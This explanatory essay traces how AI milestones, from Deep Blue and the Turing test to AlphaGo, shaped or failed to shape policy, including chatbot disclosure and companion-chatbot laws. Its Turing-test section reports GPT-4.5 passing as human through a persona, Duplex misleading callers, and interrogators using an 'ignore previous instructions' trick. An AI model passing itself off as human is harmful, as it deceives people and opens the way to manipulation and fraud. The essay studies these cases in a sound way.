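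McCarthy also described humanlike methods that programmers had given up. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, as people do, and one early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a similar position. Modern programs rejected the same move millions of times. People also divide a board into regions and think about each before considering how they interact, which nobody had yet taught a computer to do well. McCarthy argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as they play ordinary chess, but the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second a move on identical machines, so that only better ideas could win.

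Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991) conceded part of this in *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They admitted that the computer chess community had focused "on performance above all else", though they wanted AI researchers to take chess more seriously as a test bed. Their complaint that the rest of AI did not appreciate chess counts against Ensmenger's claim that deep search came to dominate AI research in general, not only chess. So does Simon's excuse for his failed forecast, that he had expected many more AI researchers to work on the problem. McCarthy recalled telling a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1970s how a student's chess program could help with recognising complex patterns. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. If sponsors were embarrassed to be seen funding computer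 chess, it probably did not divert much money from the rest of AI. The distortion seems real but mostly confined to computer chess.

Defenders of computer chess reply that its search methods, its hardware and its way of testing programs were all useful elsewhere. Of the search methods, iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, became a standard technique for many kinds of search problem. Alpha-beta search was less widely used outside chess, and Marsland wrote in 1986 that chess programs remained its major application.

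Testing is probably the best example of how chess influenced research. On ChessBase, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a leading chess program in the 1980s, calls the annual computer chess tournaments the longest-running experiment in computer science, with ratings that rose from about 1,400 in 1970 to almost 4,000. Programmers compared notes between rounds, and good ideas spread within a year or two. Schaeffer presents later contests, such as DARPA's races for driverless vehicles and the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, as successors. He shows that chess came first, but not that the later organisers learned from it.

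Some later researchers did not see the reliance on computing power as a failure. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) describes it as the method that usually wins. Ensmenger's remark that computer chess had no second act is also out of date. After DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, Kasparov argued that machine dominance had not ended the game's role as a laboratory of cognition.

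### Deep Blue

Hsu began building chess machines as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 his team's Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and the next year IBM hired him and his colleague Murray Campbell to build a better one. The new machine, Deep Blue, met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, becoming the first machine to beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed, but lost the match 4–2. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Kasparov resigned the sixth after 19 moves and lost the match 3.5–2.5.

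*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the winning machine as an IBM computer with 30 processors controlling 480 chips built only for chess. The usual figure for its speed is 200 million positions a second, but in the match it averaged 126 million in searches that lasted more than a minute, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. In three minutes it could typically examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 plies. At 35 moves a position, a search of that depth without pruning would have taken about 850 years at the average speed, so the machine depended at least as much on ideas from the 1950s, such as pruning, as on its chips.

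The usual description of the machine as "brute force" is also only partly fair. The team had concluded after 1996 that it searched well enough, and spent most of the following year on its evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features of a position to more than 8,000. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played test games to expose the gaps. The program also made its full search about two plies shallower to follow forcing lines much further, because a human opponent had once out-calculated Deep Thought in a correspondence game. This revived part of Shannon's type B strategy. But the program's knowledge was all about chess, and much of it was fixed in the circuits.

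Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov surprised experts, even though the milestone had been named in advance and the trend in computer chess ratings had pointed to that year. According to EBSCO, expert commentators unanimously expected Kasparov to win easily. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote about the match in the *New York Times*, admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

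IBM had both scientific and commercial reasons for the project, and their relative weight is hard to judge. The company put up $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser, and more than two hundred reporters came to New York. McCarthy suspected that large companies could justify chess more easily as publicity than as research. According to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, a documentary about the match implied that IBM meant the victory to raise its share price. Estimates of the project's cost differ, but the two given here are modest for that much attention. Campbell had put it at about $1 million before the machine was finished, and Ensmenger writes of millions.

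After the 1997 match, IBM dismantled the machine and Kasparov never got a rematch, which suggests that the company considered the chess finished. Hsu later wrote that he had the rights to build a bigger version independently and that Kasparov declined to play it. The 1997 machine played six games under match conditions, all against Kasparov, which was too few to give it an Elo rating, the measure applied to chess programs for the previous thirty years.

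IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, says that the technology helped with drug discovery, financial risk and finding patterns in large databases, and that the company drew on the experience when it opened a Deep Computing Institute in 1999. Some of this is plausible, since engineers who design a machine with hundreds of cooperating processors learn things that apply elsewhere. But the general-purpose half of Deep Blue was a model from IBM's existing range of parallel computers, and the chess chips had no other use. IBM does not identify a drug or financial product that would not have existed without the match.

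### Why governments did not respond

Deep Blue's victory does not appear to have led to any law, congressional hearing or public research programme. A minor hearing may have escaped notice, but there was nothing like the response to Sputnik, when Senate hearings opened within eight weeks of the launch. The most visible reaction came from AI researchers. In 1997 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a workshop, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, whose papers included "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

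One possible explanation is that the match was not seen as news about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured the share of *New York Times* articles that discussed AI each year from 1986 to 2016. From more than three million articles, they picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to judge whether each one was really about AI. The share fell after 1987, when disappointed investors and sponsors were again leaving the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply only in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz do not mention an increase in 1997.

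They did find a change in subject matter. "Chess" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI articles in 1995–1999, and a *Times* report from the match noted that pundits were calling it "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". This is weak evidence, because a keyword could appear in the published sample on the basis of only two AI articles. The method can also understate coverage, since it would miss a report that called Deep Blue simply a computer, and yearly totals can hide a few weeks of intense coverage. The safest reading is that a great many people heard about the match, but that it did little to make AI a lasting topic. If so, agenda-setting research would predict little change in the public's concerns and little pressure on officials.

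Publicity alone would probably not have been enough to change policy. Sputnik gave Senate staff a chance to advance education bills they had worked on for years, but no comparable AI proposal was ready when Deep Blue won. No agency needed the victory to defend its funding either, because a private company had paid for the machine and shut the project down after winning.

The match also gave officials nothing to fear. Deep Blue could not play checkers, let alone plan the military operations on Shannon's list. Experts quickly pointed this out, and McDermott noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the victory had no bearing on the future of AI. Coles had asked in 1994 what such a victory would mean for other areas of AI research, and answered, "Sadly, not much." Shannon had offered two conclusions in 1950, and most commentators chose the one that narrowed the meaning of thought.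 The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already done so after the 1996 match, when he told the *Times* that he used to think chess required thought.

The politics had also changed. In the 1960s and 1970s organisers matched American programs against Soviet ones, and in 1978 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article on "Chess diplomacy". A Soviet machine that beat an American champion then might have alarmed Congress, whatever it showed about computing. In 1997 an American company's computer beat a Russian in New York, more than five years after the Soviet Union dissolved, so Washington had no rival to catch up with.

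## The Turing test and machines that pass for people

In the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people mistake it for a human. Several people have since announced that a program has passed, but governments have taken almost no notice. Legislators have addressed machines' ability to pass for people by requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but these laws mostly followed other events, such as foreign propaganda on social media and the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

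### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. His wording leaves it unclear whether the machine should pose as a woman or simply as a person, but most later writers have assumed a person.

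Turing liked the game because the interrogator could ask about almost anything. His sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. In the arithmetic example, the player takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, presumably because a machine that answered instantly and correctly would be easy to identify.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This guess about the year 2000 set an easier standard than the game itself. It required interrogators to be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, but if a machine were truly indistinguishable from a person, they would be guessing at random and would be wrong half the time.

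### ELIZA

The first program that people widely treated as a conversation partner had almost none of the abilities Turing had in mind. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he wrote at MIT, partly with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency. It picked the highest-ranked keyword in each typed sentence. A rule attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts, and a second rule put some of the parts into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept whatever stood between "you" and "me", swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other verb. If it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

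The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum concluded that users were supplying the knowledge and insight they thought they found in the program.

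Weizenbaum hoped that explaining ELIZA would end people's fascination with it, but it did not. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. She presumably knew what it was, since her employer had written it. In 1976 he wrote that even very short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was alarmed less that people mistook ELIZA for a human than that they confided in it even when they knew it was a program.

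Weizenbaum was also appalled that Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist and former friend, wanted to use such programs for therapy. Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. John McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. The dispute stayed among academics and does not seem to have led to any regulation. In Kingdon's terms, Weizenbaum had identified a problem, but he had no draft law and no politician who wanted one.

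### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, turned Turing's thought experiment into an annual contest. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first one, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November, where Shieber was a referee. The prize committee, whose members included Weizenbaum, knew that no program could pass for human in an unrestricted conversation. It therefore limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten members of the public, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked to six programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the humans began.

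On average the judges ranked both people above every program. Joseph Weintraub won the $1,500 prize for the best program. Five of the ten judges had placed his program among the humans, and one newspaper headline was "Computer fools half of human panel". The program's declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies fit the topic. Three judges mistook a woman who discussed Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than a human could.

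Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, thought the contest had no clear scientific purpose. Restricting the topic did not make the task easier in any useful way, because even a conversation about Washington, DC can turn to any subject. Referees had to consider whether a question about marmosets in the city's zoo was on topic. The restrictions mainly protected the programs. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own entry as a program, Weintraub made two suggestions, and both broke the rules.

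Shieber's main argument was that a prize works when its goal lies just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959, led to a successful aircraft in 1977. Shieber asked readers to imagine an annual flying prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Somebody with springs on his shoes would win the first contest, and since nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, everyone else would build bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers would announce that human flight had made little progress. Robert Epstein, the director of the Loebner contest, had in fact said that little had changed in the 25 years since ELIZA. The second contest, in 1992, had three programs, down from six, and Weintraub won again.

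Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that philosophers had discussed the test for decades without anyone trying it, and that trying it was worthwhile in itself. He thought a guaranteed annual award would give contestants time for long-term work, and that primitive winners would encourage better entrants. He added that even research on springs might have been useful, because it could have improved the mail coach that made Mozart's 1781 journey to Vienna painful. The organisers later dropped the limits on topics, and Loebner (2003) challenged critics to say how the contest still differed from Turing's description. By then the original committee had resigned en masse, as Loebner (2001) recalled in an email.

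Shieber's argument was stronger. A yearly prize that somebody must win rewards whatever small trick beats last year's entries, and it offers a researcher with a ten-year plan nothing in the meantime. The programs that eventually did well in conversation came from research on predicting text that was unrelated to the contest. Loebner was right, though, that running the test would expose problems in its design, and later experimenters avoided several of them.

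In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford objected that the test relies on judges failing to find a difference, a basic mistake in experimental design because a judge may fail through lack of skill. It also gives no credit for partial progress. They added that a machine would have to think constantly about the impression it was making and hide any inhuman talents, so researchers who took the goal seriously would be building "an artificial con artist". A program that won the Loebner Prize had deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed.

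Hayes and Ford also thought the test made AI look like a failure. Inventors who tried to copy birds made little headway until they separated the problems of lift, power and control and solved each by whatever means worked. Useful AI was also often valuable because it differed from people, but critics who took Turing's test as the goal saw only that no program could hold a conversation. The test mostly damaged the field's reputation. Computer chess had a rating that rose every year and drew researchers into refining one method, but few AI researchers entered the Loebner contest. Its sponsorship was also small, with grants from the National Science Foundation and the private Sloan Foundation totaling $80,000.

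### Eugene Goostman, 2014

In 2014 the organisers of another contest used Turing's forecast as a pass mark. On 7 June, the sixtieth anniversary of his death, 30 judges at the Royal Society in London held five-minute typed conversations with people and programs. The next day the University of Reading, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), declared that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human, and the university had set the pass mark at more than 30 per cent. Kevin Warwick, the professor who made the declaration, called the result a "wake-up call to cybercrime".

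Ten of the 30 judges had chosen the program. Nine would have been exactly 30 per cent, which was not enough, so one judge's choice decided the milestone. With so few judges, a program that fooled people anywhere from a fifth to half of the time could plausibly have got the same score.

Shieber replied within two days, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), that the judges had been right almost 70 per cent of the time, while Turing's standard was that they should do no better than chance. He later added that, according to one judge, the five minutes had covered two conversations at once, which left time for only four or five exchanges in each. The character, a child writing in a second language, also gave the program an excuse for odd English and gaps in knowledge. *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* records that the program answered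 "Something between 2 and 4" when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has.

An older program had arguably done better. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists read interviews with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, Colby's program that imitated one, and could not tell them apart. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gives PARRY's success rate as 48 per cent. PARRY's strange answers were easier to excuse, however, because psychiatrists expect them from paranoid patients. The inventor Kurzweil had bet $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass by 2029, and he too called the announcement premature, although it favoured his side. The episode made headlines around the world but does not appear to have changed any law or budget.

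### GPT-4.5 and the controlled test

Large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, made the question worth asking again. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a series of experiments with better controls. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that interrogators in a public online game took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human in 49.7 per cent of games under the most successful set of instructions, and took real people for human in 66 per cent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a repeat of the experiment with random assignment, in which the figures were 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people. In both studies an interrogator talked to only one partner, so a lenient interrogator could call everybody human.

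Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's three-player arrangement instead. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator used a split screen to message a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Random guessing would have given the program a score of 50 per cent. The researchers specified their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

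Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, each played under two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona set also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human.

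| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMA 3.1, minimal instructions | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times as often as the reverse. This answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments designed to find nothing, since interrogators did detect a difference but mistook the machine for the human. They were not just guessing, because they spotted ELIZA in 77 per cent of its games. Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late and by a wide margin, with interrogators right about GPT-4.5 only 27 per cent of the time.

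Shieber's objection to short conversations still applies. The persona also matters, since interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73 per cent of games with it and 36 per cent without it. A shy young person can give brief, vague answers without arousing suspicion, as Goostman's teenager could, although GPT-4.5 could also answer sensibly about almost anything. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions, but few did.

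The experiment is therefore better evidence about deception than about intelligence. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and warn that models with this skill could manipulate people or spread misinformation. Unlike a chess victory, the result suggests a risk of fraud, because a machine that most people take for a human could run thousands of frauds at once.

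Even so, the result does not seem to have prompted a hearing, a bill or a change in any company's rules. The paper appeared in March 2025, two months after a California senator introduced the first major bill on companion chatbots. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, and describes state laws that grew out of concern about children, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risk. One likely reason for the lack of response is that ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, and hundreds of millions of people already knew from experience that a machine could converse. The experiment also harmed no one, and the interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine.

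### Laws that make machines identify themselves

A Google demonstration in 2018 came closer to changing the rules. On 8 May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that telephoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of realising they were talking to software. Critics objected that Google had deceived these people, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. Later versions announced at the start of a call that it was automated.

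California passed a law on bots the same year, mainly in response to automated accounts that had spread propaganda on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February, three months before the Duplex demonstration, though Duplex may later have given supporters a vivid example. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September, and it took effect in July 2019. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers websites and apps, so it probably would not apply to a telephone call to book a haircut.

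The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Under the act's timetable, the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. No single event explains the rule. The European Commission began recruiting an expert group to advise it in March 2018, before the Duplex demonstration, and in April 2019 the group wrote that people have a right to know when they are interacting with AI. The Commission included a disclosure duty in its draft act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release.

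American states have since concentrated on *companion chatbots*, programs designed to keep up a relationship with a user as a friend or partner might. California's Senate Bill 243 was proposed on 30 January 2025 and enacted on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to keep procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it also lets injured people sue, and was the first such law with protections specifically for minors.

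Events influenced the California bill both before and after it was introduced. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The bill was introduced three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* recounts that 16-year-old Adam Raine then died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it many times with ChatGPT, and that the press reported on internal Meta documents about chatbots having "romantic" exchanges with children. These stories drew more attention to the bill. Their effect was limited, as Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors on the same day he signed this one.

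Birkland's work on disasters would suggest this pattern. No legislature acted on the achievements of Goostman and GPT-4.5, but bills multiplied after the deaths, which were visible harms that grieving parents could describe to a committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that had passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in nine other states were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington's law goes furthest on imitation because it requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming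 to be human to any user, while several other states impose that rule only for minors.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine addresses the deception in Turing's game, but it does little about Weizenbaum's fear that people would become attached to programs. His secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for months will also know that it is software, and may still depend on it.

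The newest laws therefore regulate how chatbots behave. In September 2026 California required developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent audits. The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. On 28 October New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. Levy writes that a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, that it has emotions or opinions, or that they have an actual relationship. The law also forbids chatbots to flatter children or encourage secrecy.

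Once it takes effect, the law will bar companies from offering minors in New York a companion that poses as a human, as GPT-4.5 did in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell an ordinary friendly reply from a prohibited one.

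## AlphaGo and the plans of South Korea and China, 2016–2017

Governments paid little attention to Deep Blue, but AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, got a very different reception nineteen years later. Built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two days after the last game, South Korea announced that it would put 1 trillion won (about $860 million) into AI. In July 2017, less than eight weeks after AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The timing is much stronger evidence of AlphaGo's influence in South Korea than in China, though many accounts credit it with both decisions. Even in South Korea, the new money came to far less than 1 trillion won.

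### How AlphaGo played

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰. Positions are also hard to score. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the pieces, but every Go stone is worth the same, and its usefulness depends on the pattern around it. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go.

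DeepMind got one by training *neural networks*, programs with millions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output fits the examples. One of them, the *policy network*, learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players to predict the next move, and was right 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it then played against itself, and training adjusted its numbers to favour the choices that won. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error using only a signal of success or failure. DeepMind used games from this stage to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position.

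During a game, AlphaGo combined the policy and value networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It followed lines of play from the current position, preferring moves that the policy network rated as likely and that had turned out well so far. The more often it had tried a move, the less weight it gave to the policy network's rating. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick, crude game played out to the end. After many thousands of such trials, it chose the move it had explored most. The policy network reduced the number of moves the search had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind reported that it had examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had in its own. AlphaGo finally made Shannon's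 type B program, which follows only a few promising moves, work by learning which moves were promising.

Lee expected to win easily, but he lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in Seoul, in a match that ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, writes that more than 200 million people watched, and that the result came a decade before many experts had thought possible.

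AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in all three games of their match in Wuzhen, in eastern China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. According to Quartz, Ke had written before the match that "the future belongs to AI". Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* reports that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage. Fewer people in China could therefore watch this match than the 2016 one against Lee Sedol, although it was closer in time to China's plan.

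IBM and DeepMind also presented their machines differently. In the 2019 article *Deep New*, the media scholar Paolo Bory argues that IBM offered the public a fight between man and machine and kept the machine's workings mysterious, while DeepMind presented AlphaGo as creative, almost human, and something people could learn from. Consistent with this, DeepMind published its method in *Nature* six weeks before the Seoul match, whereas Kasparov complained for years about how little IBM had shown him. Hassabis still writes of AlphaGo's "creative spark" and says the win showed him that the technology was ready for science. DeepMind's story pointed to uses beyond the game, while IBM's ended with Kasparov's defeat, which may be one reason officials saw an industry in AlphaGo. The South Korean press was less enthusiastic. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reports that one headline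 was "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence".

### South Korea's trillion won

South Korea's funding pledges grew within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy* puts the science ministry's initial pledge at 30 billion won and says the trade ministry also promised an increase. On 15 March, the day of the last game, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones would rise from 13 billion to 20 billion won. Two days later, the government announced 1 trillion won over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that "thanks to the 'AlphaGo shock'" the country had learned the importance of AI before it was too late. In April, the science ministry added 100 billion won for supercomputers, which FKCCI's *S Korea to invest 100 bln won in supercomputers* also linked to AlphaGo.

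According to an early version of *Nature*'s report, reproduced in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, it was unclear whether the trillion won was new money. Part of it was not, since the total included 138.8 billion won that the government had already budgeted for 2016. That left 861.2 billion won for the next four years, or about 215 billion a year, 55 per cent above the 2016 level. Steady growth of about 18 per cent a year would have produced the same total.

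Five years of AI spending at the 2016 level would have cost 694 billion won, so South Korea's 1 trillion won announcement added at most 306 billion, less than a third of the total. The true addition was probably smaller, because AI budgets were likely to grow anyway. The increase was still larger in proportion than most ministries ever get, but South Korea was already funding AI before the AlphaGo match.

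South Korea had been preparing for some time. INDIAai's *South Korea* notes that the government was already funding AI projects such as Exobrain, a question-answering system. On 19 January 2016, seven weeks before the match, a state laboratory held a policy seminar on making the country more competitive in AI. That same month, the World Economic Forum in Davos made the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" a slogan for the idea that AI, robots and biotechnology would transform every industry. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes how quickly the slogan entered South Korean politics, and Park used it in her speech of 17 March. KISDI's *Korea National AI Strategy* (2023), a slide deck from a government policy institute, shows that interest in the slogan and in AI soared together in 2016. Because the forum and the match were two months apart, nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

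*Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) adds that the response followed a "well-worn playbook". Since its first five-year plan in 1962, the state had been choosing industries and steering money and engineers into them, usually through the big family-owned conglomerates. The report also found that investment in South Korean AI companies had risen almost every year since 2014. The match therefore gave an established system of industrial policy a new target. The speed of the announcement is the best evidence that the match mattered. Officials could hardly have planned to unveil a budget two days after a Go tournament, and Park had no reason to credit a foreign company's program if she had a better story to tell.

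### What the fund bought

Critics in South Korea mostly objected to the government leading the effort. *Korea Exposé* cites a survey in which 90 per cent of firms knew little or nothing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution that the government was asking them to join. Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, told the magazine that the government "can support and facilitate innovation, but it cannot lead it". Ahn Cheol-soo, a software entrepreneur running for president in 2017, attacked a proposed government committee on the subject as top-down control. In the *South China Morning Post*, the economist Park Dae-keun called AI a "popular government catchphrase" since the match, in a country that had long trained too few programmers. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor, saw little practical change more than a year after the match, though he saw some value in the new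 interest from ministers, companies and the press.

The most visible item in the fund was a research institute to be run jointly with companies including Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor and the web company Naver. The companies were to set it up, after which the government would pay for its core projects, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. It opened in 2016 as the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), with seven companies each contributing 3 billion won. That December, parliament impeached President Park, who had championed the institute, over a corruption scandal. The company database BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)* now lists a business of that name, founded in 2016, as a seed-stage startup with 14 employees that works on financial software and animated characters. A database entry is thin evidence about the institute's research, but AIRI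 clearly did not become a South Korean equivalent of DeepMind.

The rest of the money had more lasting results. The blogger at Behind the Black had reported complaints that it would go to industry instead of universities, but some of it did reach universities. The science university KAIST opened its own AI institute in May 2017, with research centres for two national AI programmes. McFaul and colleagues counted ten leading universities offering government-supported graduate programmes in AI by 2023, and a national AI strategy had been in place since 2019. Park's successors kept AI as a priority although they dropped many of her other policies. In Downs's terms, the enthusiasm produced institutions that outlasted it, though the one designed in the week of the match did worst.

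South Koreans looking back are mostly disappointed. A December 2025 column, Asia Business Daily's *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'*, asked why the country had "failed to fully capitalize" on the match, and described its current drive to become one of the top three AI powers as a late entry. Financial News (2026) wrote in April that American companies that started early now held the strongest position and that China had nearly caught up. Both newspapers argued for more ambition and judged the country by the hardest standard, the largest AI models in the world. It did well on other measures. McFaul and colleagues rank it third in AI patents filed between 2010 and 2021, though eleventh in research papers. Those totals combine years before and after the match, so they cannot be used to measure what the trillion won achieved.

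Hassabis returned to Seoul in April 2026 for an event marking the match's tenth anniversary, where he gave Lee a plaque, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) reports that he called Seoul the place where the modern era of AI began. He was speaking at a company event in one of Google's fastest-growing markets. Lee, who now teaches at a science university, told business leaders in July that AI would widen social gaps, according to Jo's *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (2026).

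### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik?

The best-known account of China's plan comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who had run Google's business in China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment" and noted that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. *The New York Times* had already reported on 20 July 2017, the day the plan came out, that two unnamed professors who had advised on it described AlphaGo the same way.

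Most later versions rely on that one article. Quartz and Axios both credited it at the time, and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), the most careful early study of the plan, cites it for the claim that the Lee Sedol match made officials reconsider their strategy immediately. The two advisers were in a position to know, so their testimony is useful evidence, but it still comes from two anonymous people in a single newspaper story.

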